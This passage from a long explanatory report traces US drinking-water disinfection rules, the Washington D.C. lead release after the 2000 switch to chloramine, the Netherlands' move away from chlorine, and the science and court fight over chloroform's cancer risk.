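A second round of negotiation ended in 2000, and EPA issued the resulting rules in January 2006. EPA kept the limits at 80 and 60 micrograms per litre instead of lowering them to the proposed 40 and 30, but it required utilities to meet them at every monitoring site, averaged over a year, instead of averaging all the sites together. A system whose four sites had annual THM averages of 50, 60, 60 and 130 would comply with the 1998 rule, because its overall average is 75, but its fourth site would break the 2006 rule. Most utilities also had to search their networks for the places with the highest levels and monitor there.

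This corrected the unfairness commenters had pointed out in 1979. A household at the far end of the pipes could now expect roughly the same legal protection as one beside the plant. EPA still averaged measurements over the seasons, so a summer peak could stay above 80 micrograms per liter for several months.

A companion rule required surface-water utilities to test their sources for *Cryptosporidium*. Many small systems tested first for *E. coli*, a cheaper indicator. Utilities whose source water had the most parasites had to add treatment. By then researchers had found that modest doses of ultraviolet light inactivate the parasite and form very few by-products. Utilities could add UV treatment without increasing their THMs, which made it much easier to meet both sets of rules. Later in 2006 EPA issued a separate rule for groundwater systems at risk of sewage contamination.

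### Cost and cancers avoided

In 1998 EPA estimated that the first-stage by-product rule would cost about $700 million a year. Most households would pay less than a dollar a month, but about 1 percent, served by small water systems, might pay $10 to $33. EPA relied on studies suggesting that by-products might cause 1,100 to 9,300 bladder cancers a year. It expected the rule to reduce exposure by 24 percent and assumed that cancers would fall in proportion, which gave roughly 260 to 2,200 cases avoided a year. EPA acknowledged that the true number could be zero, because nobody had shown that by-products caused the cancers.

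If the first rule prevented 2,200 cases of bladder cancer, each would cost about $320,000 to avoid. If it prevented 260, each would cost $2.7 million, and if it prevented none, the money would have bought no protection against the disease. EPA estimated that the 2006 rule would cost $79 million a year and prevent about 280 bladder cancers, or about $280,000 per case. These calculations all rely on the disputed assumption that by-products cause bladder cancer, so the lower cost per case is not evidence that the second rule was a better investment.

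EPA said it acted anyway because more than 200 million people drank disinfected water and it was prudent "to err on the side of public health protection". This principle is reasonable for a rule that costs most households a few dollars a year, but less convincing for a household paying $30 a month, especially if its small utility has more urgent problems with leaks or microbes.

### Too costly or too weak?

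Many who commented on the early drafts wanted EPA to avoid limits so low that utilities would have to buy expensive equipment or weaken their disinfection. Fumento's *Dirty Water*, the 1996 article that used Peru as a warning, also objected that the rule proposed in 1994 would weaken disinfection. Precursor removal and the benchmark address much of that objection, but not the one about cost, whose merit depends on whether by-products cause cancer at the levels found in tap water.

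Critics on the other side included the negotiators who wanted activated carbon or membranes from the start. They had a fair point about timing, because a regulator that waits for evidence on hundreds of by-products can always find a reason to keep waiting. The first stage was meant to be a compromise until better evidence arrived, but the second stage kept the limits of 80 and 60, which are still in force.

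Olson (2026), an environmental advocate, told a House committee in February that disinfection by-products were among the significant health risks remaining in American water. He called the law's process for setting standards broken and urged utilities to install modern treatment that removes many contaminants together, in place of rules for one "contaminant of the month" after another. Treatment that removes organic matter would work well against by-products, because most of them form from the same precursors. It may not be worth the price in every town, and households on small systems would again pay the most.

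### The planned revision

The law requires EPA to review its drinking-water standards at least every six years. In January 2017 the agency identified eight as candidates for revision, including those for THMs, haloacetic acids, *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium*. According to *Is Your Water System Ready for the Potential MDBP Rule Revisions?*, environmental groups sued in 2019 over delays in the review, and a 2020 settlement required EPA to propose changes by July 2025.

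EPA's *Public Engagements* lists public meetings the agency held in 2020 and 2021 on subjects that included unregulated by-products, the removal of precursors and *Legionella*, a bacterium that can grow in pipes. The National Drinking Water Advisory Council sent EPA 13 recommendations in late 2023, and in August 2024 EPA invited small utilities to advise on the rule changes. EPA missed the original date and, according to Hazen and Sawyer's *Will the EPA Change Drinking Water Rules for Microbes and Disinfection Byproducts*, obtained an extension to July 30, 2027 for the proposal and to October 2, 2028 for the final rule.

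EPA's *Potential Revisions of Microbial and Disinfection Byproducts Rules* gives summer 2027 as the expected date for proposed revisions. EPA is also looking at chlorate and nitrosamines, by-products that it does not yet regulate. Chloramine can form nitrosamines, so a utility that adopted chloramine to reduce THMs may have increased a risk that the THM test cannot detect. Any revision must maintain or strengthen the protection of public health.

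The schedule looks uncertain. AMWA, an association of large city water utilities, noticed that the regulatory agenda EPA published on July 7, 2026 left out the revision, which earlier agendas had consistently included. EPA's website still gave the 2027 date. The omission suggests that the work is not a priority, but it does not cancel the deadline. Roberson, Russell and Lopez (2026), in *Microbial And Disinfection Byproducts Regulations*, expect utilities to have to comply in about mid-2031 if EPA keeps to its timetable.

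## Washington, 2000–2004: a change of disinfectant releases lead

On November 1, 2000, Washington, D.C. switched the residual disinfectant in its pipes from free chlorine to chloramine to meet the by-product limits that EPA adopted in 1998. THM levels fell as planned, but lead at thousands of taps rose far above the level at which federal rules require action. Most residents learned how bad the contamination was from a newspaper, more than three years after the switch.

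Three bodies shared responsibility for the water. The Washington Aqueduct, part of the US Army Corps of Engineers, treats water from the Potomac River and sells it. The District of Columbia Water and Sewer Authority (WASA, now DC Water) delivers it and tests for lead at customers' taps. EPA's regional office in Philadelphia supervises both, whereas nearly every state supervises its own water systems.

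### Why the city switched

In the mid-1990s, after tests repeatedly found coliform bacteria in the city's pipes, the Washington Aqueduct raised free chlorine from roughly 1–2 milligrams per litre to as much as 4, and later kept it between 2.2 and 3.2. EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007) treats this as the first step towards the later lead problem.

More chlorine also produced more THMs. According to the fact sheet that EPA issued with the study, *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*, the highest quarterly average in 1999 was 84 micrograms per litre, and one sample reached 207. From January 2002 the annual average could not exceed 80. The 1999 peak left little margin, though a single quarter at 84 does not prove that Washington would have broken the annual limit. Chloramine, which many utilities had adopted after the 1979 limit as a cheap way to cut THMs, lowered by-products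 by an estimated 47 percent on average.

### What chlorine had been doing to the pipes

In 2003 WASA estimated that about 23,000 of its 120,000 service lines, the small pipes that connect houses to the main, were lead. A mineral crust called scale forms inside lead pipes. The federal lead rule of 1991 was based on the assumption that this scale was mostly lead carbonates, which dissolve less at high pH, so the Aqueduct added lime to raise the pH.

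The heavy chlorine dose of the 1990s had produced a different scale in Washington. Free chlorine oxidises dissolved lead to lead dioxide:

Pb²⁺ + HOCl + H₂O → PbO₂ + Cl⁻ + 3H⁺

Lead dioxide is much less soluble than the carbonates in ordinary drinking water, so it kept lead out of the water. But it is stable only while the water remains strongly oxidising, and chloramine is a weaker oxidant than free chlorine. After the switch, the lead dioxide began to gain electrons and dissolve:

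PbO₂ + 4H⁺ + 2e⁻ → Pb²⁺ + 2H₂O

The evidence for this account is good. Lead pipes that had carried only chlorinated water contained mostly lead dioxide, with traces of carbonates. The Aqueduct also went back to free chlorine for about a month each spring to control bacteria, which made it possible to compare lead levels under the two disinfectants. EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine* describes tests at seven homes around the changeover of April 2004. At two of them, lead was up to ten times lower with free chlorine than with chloramine. In EPA's later analysis of fuller data, the service line released an average of 157 micrograms of lead per set of samples with free chlorine and 470 with chloramine.

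At the request of WASA and the Aqueduct, EPA lowered the minimum pH in the pipes from 7.7 to 7.0, effective July 2000. According to models, lead dioxide tolerates a lower pH well, but the carbonates do not. The lower minimum may therefore have done little harm until chloramine altered the scale. EPA blamed the combination of lead pipes, heavy chlorination, low and varying pH, and chloramine, and cautioned that other cities would not necessarily have the same trouble.

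### Lead at the tap

The "action level" for lead is 15 micrograms per litre. A utility exceeds it if more than 10 percent of its samples are above 15, so the figure that counts is the 90th percentile, the level that nine samples in ten do not exceed. Exceeding it obliges the utility to inform the public and, if corrosion treatment is already in place, to start replacing lead pipes. These are the results as EPA's contractors recalculated them, apart from WASA's original figure for 2000–2001:

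| Period | Residual disinfectant | Homes | 90th percentile (µg/L) | Share above 15 µg/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 1993 | Free chlorine, lower dose | 119 | 29 | 19% |
| Jan–June 1997 | Free chlorine, higher dose | 112 | 6 | 4% |
| July–Sept 1999 | Free chlorine, higher dose | 55 | 12 | 5% |
| July 2000–June 2001, as reported | Both | 50 | 8 | 8% |
| July 2000–June 2001, corrected | Both | 53 | 36 | 17% |
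| July 2001–June 2002 | Chloramine | 53 | 75 | 49% |
| Jan–June 2003 | Chloramine | 104 | 40 | 26% |
| July–Dec 2003 | Chloramine | 108 | 61 | 32% |
| Jan–June 2004 | Chloramine | 108 | 58 | 68% |

The first row predates the switch to chloramine. Lead had been high when the chlorine dose was lower, and fell after the Aqueduct raised it. Nobody seems to have realised before the switch that chlorine was protecting the pipes.

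### How the problem came to light

In February 2000, nine months before the switch, EPA let WASA cut its lead testing from at least 100 homes every six months to 50 homes once a year, because its recent results had been good. In the first year of the new schedule, WASA took 40 samples before the switch and only 13 after it, all in June 2001. Lead exceeded 15 micrograms per litre in three of the 40 and six of the 13. WASA then left some samples out of its calculation and reported a 90th percentile of 8 micrograms per litre. EPA discovered the omission in 2004 and raised the figure to 36.

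WASA therefore did not report a problem until August 26, 2002, after the next round of tests. EPA hired Marc Edwards, a corrosion expert at Virginia Tech, in May 2003. He identified chloramine as the probable cause, according to EPA's *Review of the Interim Optimal Corrosion Control Treatment for Washington, D.C.* (2007). EPA (2004) dates his written report to October 2003.

Meanwhile, WASA was testing homes with lead service lines, partly because a line that passed the test counted towards its replacement quota. Water in 3,372 of the 4,613 homes tested had more than 15 micrograms of lead per litre, according to *District of Columbia's Drinking Water* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Plumbing & Mechanical's *D.C. Homes Exceed EPA Lead Levels* says that WASA notified homeowners in November 2003 and held a public meeting in December, but that homeowners learned the extent of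 the problem only from the Washington Post of January 31, 2004. That was 39 months after the switch and 17 months after WASA's report to EPA.

WASA had issued public notices about the lead. The lead rule required a public education programme within 60 days of an exceedance, and EPA found only a few violations of this requirement. But the required wording was confusing, and the rule did not require utilities to tell people how much lead was in their own water. Community groups complained that WASA's notices conveyed no urgency. A utility could apparently follow most of the rule and still leave people unaware that they should stop drinking unfiltered water.

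### The remedy

The obvious remedy was to go back to free chlorine. Thomas Jacobus, the Aqueduct's general manager, told The Washington Times (2004) that this would break EPA's by-product rules. EPA also argued that switching back might increase the risk of cancer, and perhaps of miscarriage, for everyone on the Aqueduct's water to reduce lead for some of them. EPA's argument was reasonable as long as a better option existed.

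The better option was orthophosphate, an additive that forms a protective coating inside lead pipes. The Aqueduct tried it in one part of the city in June 2004 and extended it to the rest in August. Lead fell below the action level in the first half of 2005, and by early 2015 the 90th percentile was 4 micrograms per litre, according to EPA (2015). Washington also kept its lower THM levels.

Replacing the pipes was slower. WASA owned the part of each line under public land, and only 2 percent of homeowners paid to replace their own part in fiscal years 2003 and 2004. Cutting a lead pipe can also shake lead particles loose, so a partly replaced line may release more lead for a while.

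### Did the lead harm children?

Lead damages the developing brain. GAO cites one estimate that infants who drink formula or juice mixed with tap water can get up to 60 percent of their lead intake from that water.

The first official findings, reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in spring 2004, were reassuring. CDC had blood test results for 201 people from homes with more than 300 micrograms of lead per litre of water. None had reached its level of concern, then 10 micrograms per decilitre of blood for children and 25 for adults. CDC added that the water might have caused a small increase in blood lead, but this got less attention than the finding that no one had reached the level of concern.

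Guidotti, Calhoun and colleagues (2007), in *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004*, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger screening programme. Between February and July 2004 the city tested 6,834 residents, including 2,342 children under six. Sixty-five of these children had elevated blood lead, and 46 of them lived in homes without lead service lines. Investigators usually found another source, most often old paint.

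Most of the children tested had no lead service line, so the figure of 46 is less reassuring than it looks. Blood lead was elevated in 5.3 percent of the children with lead lines and about 2.3 percent of the others. Guidotti and colleagues point out that houses with lead pipes also tend to have lead paint, so the water may not explain the difference.

A more serious weakness of both studies was their timing. By 2004 people had been flushing their taps, fitting filters or drinking bottled water, and blood lead falls by about half within a month or so after exposure ends. A blood test in March 2004 could easily miss lead that a baby had drunk in 2002.

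In a 2009 study described in *Out of Plumb*, Edwards and Dana Best, a Washington paediatrician, compared blood tests of the city's infants and toddlers from before, during and after the lead release. Among children up to about 16 months old, elevated blood lead was more than four times as common in 2001–2003 as in 2000. Among children up to 30 months old, they found no strong citywide effect, but the rate rose 2.4 times between 2000 and 2003 in the neighbourhoods most exposed to lead in water. The study was observational, and other things may have changed in those neighbourhoods, but paint does not readily explain a sudden rise among the youngest children that followed the lead release.

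In 2010 a House subcommittee concluded that CDC's report had misled the public and that thousands of blood tests were missing from its data. CDC stated in a notice that year that its survey of 201 people could not be used to judge how much the water had contributed to blood lead in the city. The following year, CDC researchers who had analysed blood tests from 1998 to 2006 linked lead service lines to higher blood lead. The risk was greater when the water was treated with chloramine alone than with free chlorine or with chloramine and orthophosphate.

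Guidotti and colleagues (2007) disclosed that four of the paper's ten authors had contract support from WASA. In a statement to a House committee, Edwards (2016) challenged the paper's funding, data and timeline. He was right about at least part of the timeline, since the paper dates the switch to November 2002, two years late. Edwards had his own earlier diagnosis to defend, but CDC's later analysis points the same way. So does *Changes in Blood Lead Levels Associated with Use of Chloramines in Water* (Miranda, Kim and colleagues, 2006), which linked chloramine to higher blood lead in 7,270 records from a North Carolina county, especially in older housing. The water very likely raised blood lead in some of Washington's youngest children, but how many, and with what lasting effect, is much less certain.

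### Chloramine's own by-products

Chloramine reacts with certain organic compounds containing nitrogen to form the nitrosamine N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. DiLoreto, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Factors Influencing Variability in Disinfection Byproducts and Their Toxicity*, sampled eight American utilities during 2024. In the five that used chloramine, NDMA averaged about 5 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per litre, and one site averaged about 13.

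These amounts are thousands of times smaller than the usual THM levels, but NDMA is a much more potent carcinogen in animals. EPA estimates that drinking water with 0.7 nanograms per litre over a lifetime adds a cancer risk of one in a million, so the added risk at 5 nanograms per litre would be about seven in a million. The World Health Organization's guideline value is 100 nanograms per litre. By either standard, the risk from NDMA at these levels is small.

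DiLoreto and colleagues also estimated how toxic each utility's mixture of by-products would be to cells by adding up laboratory results for the separate compounds. Unregulated compounds accounted for at least 75 percent of the total estimated toxicity. A utility that used free chlorine had the highest total, followed by two that used chloramine. The study therefore gives no reason to think chloramine is generally worse, but it does suggest that a fall in THMs is a poor guide to how much less toxic the water has become.

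Another by-product went unidentified for more than forty years. Chemists had noticed an unknown product of decaying chloramine by about 1981, and several groups tried to characterise it up to the mid-1990s. It was hard to isolate because it occurred among much larger amounts of ordinary salts. In 2024 Fairey and colleagues separated it with ion chromatography, which sorts charged particles by how strongly they stick to a column, and worked out its composition with a very precise mass spectrometer. It was the chloronitramide anion, Cl–N–NO₂⁻. Chloramine forms it by reacting with a nitrogen compound released as other chloramine breaks down:

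NH₂Cl + NO₂⁺ → Cl–N–NO₂⁻ + 2H⁺

This reaction involves no organic matter. A utility that removes organic precursors to reduce THMs therefore does not remove the ingredients of chloronitramide, which come from the disinfectant itself.

Fairey and colleagues found chloronitramide anion in all 40 chloraminated tap waters they tested, at a median of 23 micrograms per litre, and noted that chloraminated systems serve more than 113 million Americans. Thornhill, Laszakovits and colleagues (2026), in *Chloronitramide Anion Quantitation in Tap Waters by Ion Chromatography with Electrical Conductivity*, developed a cheaper test that ordinary water laboratories could adopt. They found 22 to 314 micrograms per litre in eight chloraminated waters and traces in three waters treated with free chlorine. Some of these levels are above the legal limit for total THMs, but concentration alone does not show how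 harmful a compound is. In January 2026, Thornhill and colleagues described the compound's toxicity as unknown, with biological tests under way.

### Which checks would have worked?

A test on old pipes could probably have caught the lead problem. In March 2004 WASA began circulating water through lead pipe taken from its own system, and lead levels came close to the highest found in people's homes, according to EPA's *Summary of Research Relevant to the D.C. Lead Issue*. If the Aqueduct had done this in 1999 using pipe that had carried chlorinated water, and then switched to chloramine, it should have seen lead rise. It is harder to say how soon, because the pipes tested in 2004 had already carried chloramine for years. New lead pipe would not have worked because it lacks the lead dioxide scale.

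A calculation would probably not have revealed the problem, because the accepted model dealt with carbonates and the study that found lead dioxide in Cincinnati's pipes appeared only in 2001. EPA's disinfection benchmark would not have helped either, because it applied to microbes. EPA now advises utilities to study corrosion before they introduce chloramine.

The Aqueduct could also have tried chloramine in one district first, such as the part of the network, separated by valves, where it tested orthophosphate. Without a trial, normal sampling after the switch would still have exposed the problem. Even if readings above 15 micrograms per litre had been only half as common as in June 2001, a full round of 100 homes would almost certainly have exceeded the action level. WASA would have known by the summer of 2001 and could have warned people two and a half years before the newspaper did.

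Jacobus said in 2004 that nobody had known about the lead effect at the time of the switch to chloramine. He later told WTOP (2016) that the mistake was introducing chloramine without orthophosphate. A study for the Aqueduct had examined orthophosphate in 1998, so the option was available. However, EPA notes that researchers still do not know how well it works on pipes coated with lead dioxide.

None of these checks would have caught chloronitramide. In 2000 chemists knew that chloraminated water contained a compound they could not identify, but they had no pure sample to test for toxicity. This gave the Aqueduct little reason to wait, because chlorinated water also contained many unidentified compounds.

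## The Netherlands: tap water without chlorine

While Washington replaced one residual disinfectant with another, Dutch water companies phased theirs out completely over about three decades after Rook found THMs in Rotterdam's water. In 2005 the last Dutch plant that disinfected with chlorine switched to ultraviolet (UV) light (Smeets, Medema and van Dijk, *The Dutch secret*, 2009).

The change mainly affected the western cities, where the groundwater is brackish. These cities depend heavily on the Rhine and the Meuse, which carry sewage and industrial waste from several countries. In the north, east and south, companies had always pumped clean groundwater and never chlorinated it. ILT's *Drinkwaterkwaliteit 2024* (2025), the national inspectorate's annual report, puts surface water's share of Dutch drinking water at about 35 percent.

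### Who decided

The water companies made the change without an order from a court or regulator. Dutch law sets standards for the water but does not require companies to disinfect it, so they could decide. They did much of the work through Kiwa, the waterworks' testing and research institute. Kiwa set up a working group on chlorine in 1977 and a larger committee that worked from 1980 to 1984. Most of the committee's members, including Rook, came from water companies, and government health officials attended as observers. Smeets and colleagues mention "stormy debates" before the companies agreed to use less chlorine wherever possible.

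In Kiwa's *Neveneffecten van de chloring* (1984), a report on the side-effects of chlorination, the committee found no proof that by-products caused cancer in people. But some studies suggested a link with tumours of the bladder and bowel, and chlorinated water caused more mutations in bacteria. The committee thought this evidence was enough reason to reduce by-products but too uncertain to justify drastic decisions. The 1978 working group had already advised that any substitute for chlorine should disinfect at least as well and do less harm.

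### One use of chlorine at a time

Dutch plants used chlorine for several purposes, and the companies began with those that did least to protect customers from infection. Between 1976 and 1979 they cut their total use from 2,100 tonnes a year to 1,250:

| Use | Purpose | What replaced it | Cut by 1979, as a share of all chlorine used in 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | To stop growth in long pipelines carrying partly treated water | No chlorine in cold weather and less in summer; later, better filtering before transport | 23% |
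| Breakpoint | To remove ammonium | Storage in reservoirs, and bacteria that consume ammonium | 9% |
| Final dose | To kill remaining microbes | Almost unchanged at this stage | 1% |

The highest THM level fell from well over 100 micrograms per litre to about 50.

Ammonium mattered because the first chlorine added combines with it to make chloramine, and few THMs form. Once the ammonium has run out, at the "breakpoint", free chlorine remains and THMs form quickly. In one comparison, a dose of 15 parts of chlorine to one of ammonium produced 10 to 20 micrograms of THMs per litre, and a dose of 36 parts to one produced 80 micrograms. In the 1960s the rivers often held more than 5 milligrams of ammonium per litre in winter, too much for bacteria to remove in the cold. By the early 1980s the level had fallen to 1 or 2 milligrams. The company that ran the Biesbosch reservoirs, which store water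 from the Meuse, could then take in water selectively and rely on bacteria to remove the remaining ammonium.

The companies had also expected that removing precursors would lower THMs a lot, but partial removal had little effect in their plants. They were adding so little chlorine that the dose, rather than the organic matter, limited how much THM formed. American plants probably gained more from the same treatment because they used more chlorine. After the Dutch result, the committee turned its attention to the final dose, which the 1978 working group had wanted to keep.

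### Amsterdam lowers the dose to zero

The Hague already did not add a regular final dose of chlorine. Its last treatment step was slow sand filtration, and it chlorinated only when tests found coliform bacteria in the filtered water. Amsterdam's two plants also ended with slow sand filters. Tests from 1979 to 1981 showed that for much of the year their water met the legal standards before chlorination.

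Kiwa also lists harms from the final chlorine dose in Amsterdam. The dose made the water more mutagenic, killed more trout eggs in an experiment at one plant, and made the water taste worse to a tasting panel. It also doubled the carbon that bacteria could feed on, because chlorine oxidises organic matter into more digestible forms. In principle, bacteria could grow faster once the chlorine had run out, although Amsterdam had seen no general increase in bacteria in its pipes.

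From mid-1982 the city lowered the chlorine dose by 0.1 milligrams per litre each month. It had planned to pause for a year at 0.2, but by March 1983 it had stopped adding chlorine. It still called the change a trial, kept testing the water at the plants and in the pipes, and put off a final decision until 1985. Both plants kept equipment ready to chlorinate in an emergency.

### What protects the water now

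Dutch companies start with the cleanest source they can get. Around each well they keep a strictly protected zone that water takes about 60 days to cross, long enough for most microbes to die or be filtered out by the soil. Larger restricted areas, which cover 4.4 percent of the country's land, give decades of warning of chemical pollution.

River water needs more treatment. Companies store it in reservoirs and close the intake when fish, mussels or water fleas in monitoring tanks react to a pollutant. Where they can, they let partly treated water seep through the coastal dunes, which removes more than 99.999999 percent of the microbes that cause disease. A plant without dunes has to combine several weaker barriers, such as settling, filtration, ozone, UV light and slow sand filters, so that if one fails, the others still remove some of the microbes.

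A chlorine residual also stops bacteria from multiplying in the pipes. The Dutch do this by limiting the carbon that bacteria can use. Simple treatment of groundwater usually leaves less than 10 micrograms per litre. Ozone adds to this carbon by breaking large organic molecules into pieces that bacteria can eat, so plants that use it need two filters. In the first, bacteria eat the carbon, and the second catches the bacteria that wash out. Kiwa tests pipe materials to make sure that they do not feed bacteria, and engineers design newer networks so that the water moves fast enough to carry sediment away.

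The pipes also have to keep dirt out. Companies hold the pressure steady, fit valves that stop water flowing back from buildings that could contaminate the supply, and follow a strict hygiene code during repairs. Dutch pipes also leak much less than American or British ones. Smeets and colleagues put Dutch leakage at generally under 3 percent. The Water Network's *Do We Need To Disinfect Tap Water For It To Be Safe?* cites a 2016 article in Science by Rosario-Ortiz and colleagues that gives a higher Dutch figure: 6 percent, compared with 16 percent in the United States and 25 percent in the United Kingdom.

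### One infection per 10,000 people

Since 2001 Dutch law has required companies that use surface water to show that the drinking water they make from it infects no more than one person in 10,000 a year. They calculate this separately for viruses and for parasites such as *Giardia*. EPA had aimed for the same figure.

Nobody can check the target by testing tap water. On EPA's assumption of a 2 percent risk per *Giardia* cyst, the target allows 0.005 cysts per person a year, or one cyst in about 146,000 litres for someone who drinks two litres a day. Companies instead count the microbes in the river, where there are enough to find, and estimate how many each treatment step removes. Water from a river with ten cysts per litre, the top of the Dutch range, would need treatment that lets through fewer than one in about 1.5 million.

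The calculations showed that full-scale plants often removed far fewer microbes than experiments had predicted, and that short failures added greatly to the risk. If a plant normally lets through one microbe in a million, but a fault on a single day lets through one in a thousand, that day accounts for almost three-quarters of the year's risk.

Meeting the target is still difficult. ILT reports that three of the six production sites companies assessed in 2024 missed it for at least one organism. The companies are making improvements at those sites. A calculated risk above the target does not mean that anyone fell ill, and a risk of this size would be almost impossible to detect in health records. The target allows a hundred infections a year with each organism in a city of a million people.

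### Is a residual worth keeping?

Supporters of a chlorine residual see it as a last defence if treatment fails or dirty water gets into the pipes. Smeets and colleagues reply that it gives poor protection. Water reaches homes near the plant before the chlorine has had much time to act. Organic matter in sewage that enters a pipe quickly uses up the chlorine, and *Cryptosporidium* survives chlorine anyway. Chlorine also kills *E. coli* sooner than most disease-causing microbes, so contaminated water with a residual can pass the standard *E. coli* test while still being unsafe.

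Smeets and colleagues count only three outbreaks from Dutch public water supplies between 1945 and 2009. In 1962 sewage probably entered a main in Amsterdam, and five people caught typhoid. In 1981 a foreign navy ship in Rotterdam pumped wastewater into the network, and 609 people fell ill. In 2001 someone connected drinking-water pipes to a supply meant for flushing toilets. The United States recorded 261 outbreaks in seven years, but it also had many times the population and many more small, poorly run systems, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of residual disinfectant.

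Smeets and colleagues also note that most of the 61 European outbreaks in another study happened in systems with a residual. This is weak evidence, because most European systems may have had a residual. Their comparison of *E. coli* tests is more useful, but less favourable to the Netherlands than they suggest. In the early 2000s, about 0.1 percent of samples from Dutch pipes were positive, against 0.03 to 0.04 percent in the United Kingdom, which chlorinates. The Dutch figure includes some related bacteria, and chlorine may have hidden contamination in the British samples, so the true difference could be smaller or reversed.

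Their reply is strongest for a large inflow of sewage. A residual could still help against a small leak of fairly clean water, and there were some possible examples in 2024. Five times that year, Dutch water companies told an area with more than 10,000 connections to boil its water, after two such notices in 2021 and one in 2023. All five areas used groundwater. The companies suspected faults such as leaking storage tanks, and one thought heavy rain had contributed. Chlorine might have killed the bacteria, or it might have delayed the discovery of the leaks. The notices show that Dutch companies depend on frequent testing and quick warnings.

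### By-products and European limits

According to the Flemish environment agency, VMM, the European Union limits total THMs to 100 micrograms per litre and five haloacetic acids to 60. Suppliers had until January 12, 2026 to meet the haloacetic acid limit. The American limit is lower for THMs, at 80, and the same for haloacetic acids.

The Dutch THM limit is much stricter. The national drinking-water decree (Wettenbank, *Drinkwaterbesluit*, 2011, as amended in December 2022) requires a company that disinfects with chlorine to keep total THMs at or below 25 micrograms per litre in 90 percent of samples and never above 50. If a company does not use chlorine, a reading of 1 microgram per litre requires an investigation. The Netherlands uses the European figure for haloacetic acids.

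Actual levels are usually far lower. In 2024, seven of 1,264 Dutch tests found more than 1 microgram of chloroform per litre. In May 2026 WML, the water company for the province of Limburg, reported total THMs below 0.1 micrograms per litre, compared with an American median of 36 in the late 1980s.

Giving up chlorine has not removed every disinfection by-product from Dutch water. Waternet, Amsterdam's water company, reported that 90 percent of its 2025 samples from one plant contained at most 1.7 micrograms of bromate per litre, compared with a Dutch limit of 5 micrograms for plants that disinfect. A few plants still used chlorine dioxide in 2008, though too little to leave a measurable residual. Chlorite and chlorate, the breakdown products of chlorine dioxide, still turn up in Dutch water at levels well below the legal limits.

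### Could a city with leaking pipes copy it?

The Netherlands has unusual advantages. Most of its water comes from the ground, and dunes can filter much of the rest. The country is flat, which makes it easier to keep the pressure even, and it is rich enough to maintain its pipes. Its water companies also share a research programme, so they can use the results of a trial in one city elsewhere.

Smeets and colleagues do not say what the system costs. Amsterdam spent only about 150,000 guilders a year on chlorine, so giving it up cannot have saved enough to pay for much new treatment. But sound pipes also waste less water, and a city with old pipes will eventually have to replace them whether or not it uses chlorine.

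Rosario-Ortiz and Speight (2020), in *Can drinking water without chlorine and other disinfectants still be safe?*, suggest that utilities should consider no longer keeping a disinfectant residual in the water and concentrate on replacing old pipes and improving treatment. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but the pipes and treatment should come first. A city that stopped chlorinating before improving them would lose some protection against dirty water drawn in through leaks, and bacteria could multiply if the water still contained enough food for them. Any lead pipes might also release lead into the water, as they did in Washington.

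While still chlorinating, such a city could start by removing more organic matter, repairing the worst mains and keeping the pressure up. These steps would reduce both by-products and infections even if the city went no further. Once tests showed that the water stayed clean and few bacteria grew in it, the city could gradually lower the chlorine dose in one district, as Amsterdam did across its whole supply, and keep the equipment ready in case it had to resume chlorination. Chlorine is still the safer choice for a city that cannot afford the repairs.

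## How much cancer do the by-products cause?

The Dutch companies gave up chlorine without proof that its by-products caused cancer in people, and more than forty years later there is still no proof. EPA now thinks that chloroform, the by-product behind the 1979 limit, is unlikely to cause cancer at the levels found in tap water. But researchers who work from studies of people attribute thousands of bladder cancers a year to chlorinated water. Both could be right if a different by-product causes the cancers, but nobody has identified one that does. The human studies make it more likely than not that chlorinated water has caused some bladder cancer, but they are too uncertain to support any particular number of cases.

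### Chloroform and damaged tissue

In 1979 EPA assumed that any dose of a carcinogen adds some risk. The assumption suits chemicals that damage DNA directly, because one altered cell can in principle grow into a tumour. Chloroform seems to work differently. A high dose kills cells in the liver or kidney, and the surviving cells divide to replace them. Each division is another chance for a mutation. If chloroform causes cancer only in this way, a dose too small to damage the tissue adds no cancers. The doses in the National Cancer Institute's 1976 test were so high that its results are consistent with either explanation.

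By 1998 an expert panel, organised by the International Life Sciences Institute under EPA's auspices, had concluded that chloroform was unlikely to cause cancer below a certain dose. EPA agreed that March, although it said the precise mechanism was not established. It then calculated a health goal as it would for an ordinary poison, by dividing a dose that seemed safe in animals by a safety margin. Based on cancer alone, a margin of 1,000 gave a goal of 600 micrograms per litre. Chloroform also harms the liver in other ways at lower doses, so EPA proposed a goal of 300 micrograms per litre.

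The utilities' coalition had wanted this same figure, 0.3 milligrams per litre, in 1979. The coalition was probably right that chloroform had a threshold, but not right to leave out the other three THMs.

### The court case over a goal of zero

EPA's final rule, issued in December 1998, set the health goal for chloroform at zero. The agency still described the science behind a threshold as well founded, but it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before giving up a long-held policy, and it could not do so before Congress's November deadline.

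The Chlorine Chemistry Council and the Chemical Manufacturers Association sued. A health goal does not bind water utilities, but it can affect what companies pay to clean up polluted land. At one hazardous-waste site, EPA had set a clean-up target of 6 micrograms of chloroform per litre because it estimated that this level carried a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The legal limit for total THMs in tap water was then 100 micrograms per litre.

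The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science". In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Environmental Law Reporter, 2000), EPA argued that a goal above zero would be a major change of policy. The judges replied that only the result would change, since EPA's own guidelines already dropped the no-threshold assumption when the evidence was good enough. EPA also said it was waiting for its advisers. The judges held that "available" meant available when the agency decided, because later evidence might always contradict a finding.

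EPA's best argument was that it was unsure how much of a person's chloroform came from drinking water. It had assumed 80 percent and was considering 20 percent, which would lower the goal from 300 to 70. The judges said this uncertainty could justify a goal of 70, but not one outside the range of 70 to 300.

The advisory board's draft report came out on February 11, 2000, the day of the oral argument, and supported a threshold. EPA then stopped defending its decision. The court struck down the zero goal on March 31, and EPA removed it from the regulations.

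In 1978 the same court had told EPA that gaps in knowledge did not excuse delay in controlling contaminants. The chemical makers won in 2000 on much the same principle, that the agency should act on the evidence it has, whether that leads to a stricter rule or a looser one.

In 2006 EPA adopted a goal of 0.07 milligrams per litre. It started from a daily dose that it considered safe over a lifetime, 0.01 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and assumed a 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres a day and gets 20 percent of their chloroform from water:

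0.01 × 70 ÷ 2 × 0.20 = 0.07 mg/L

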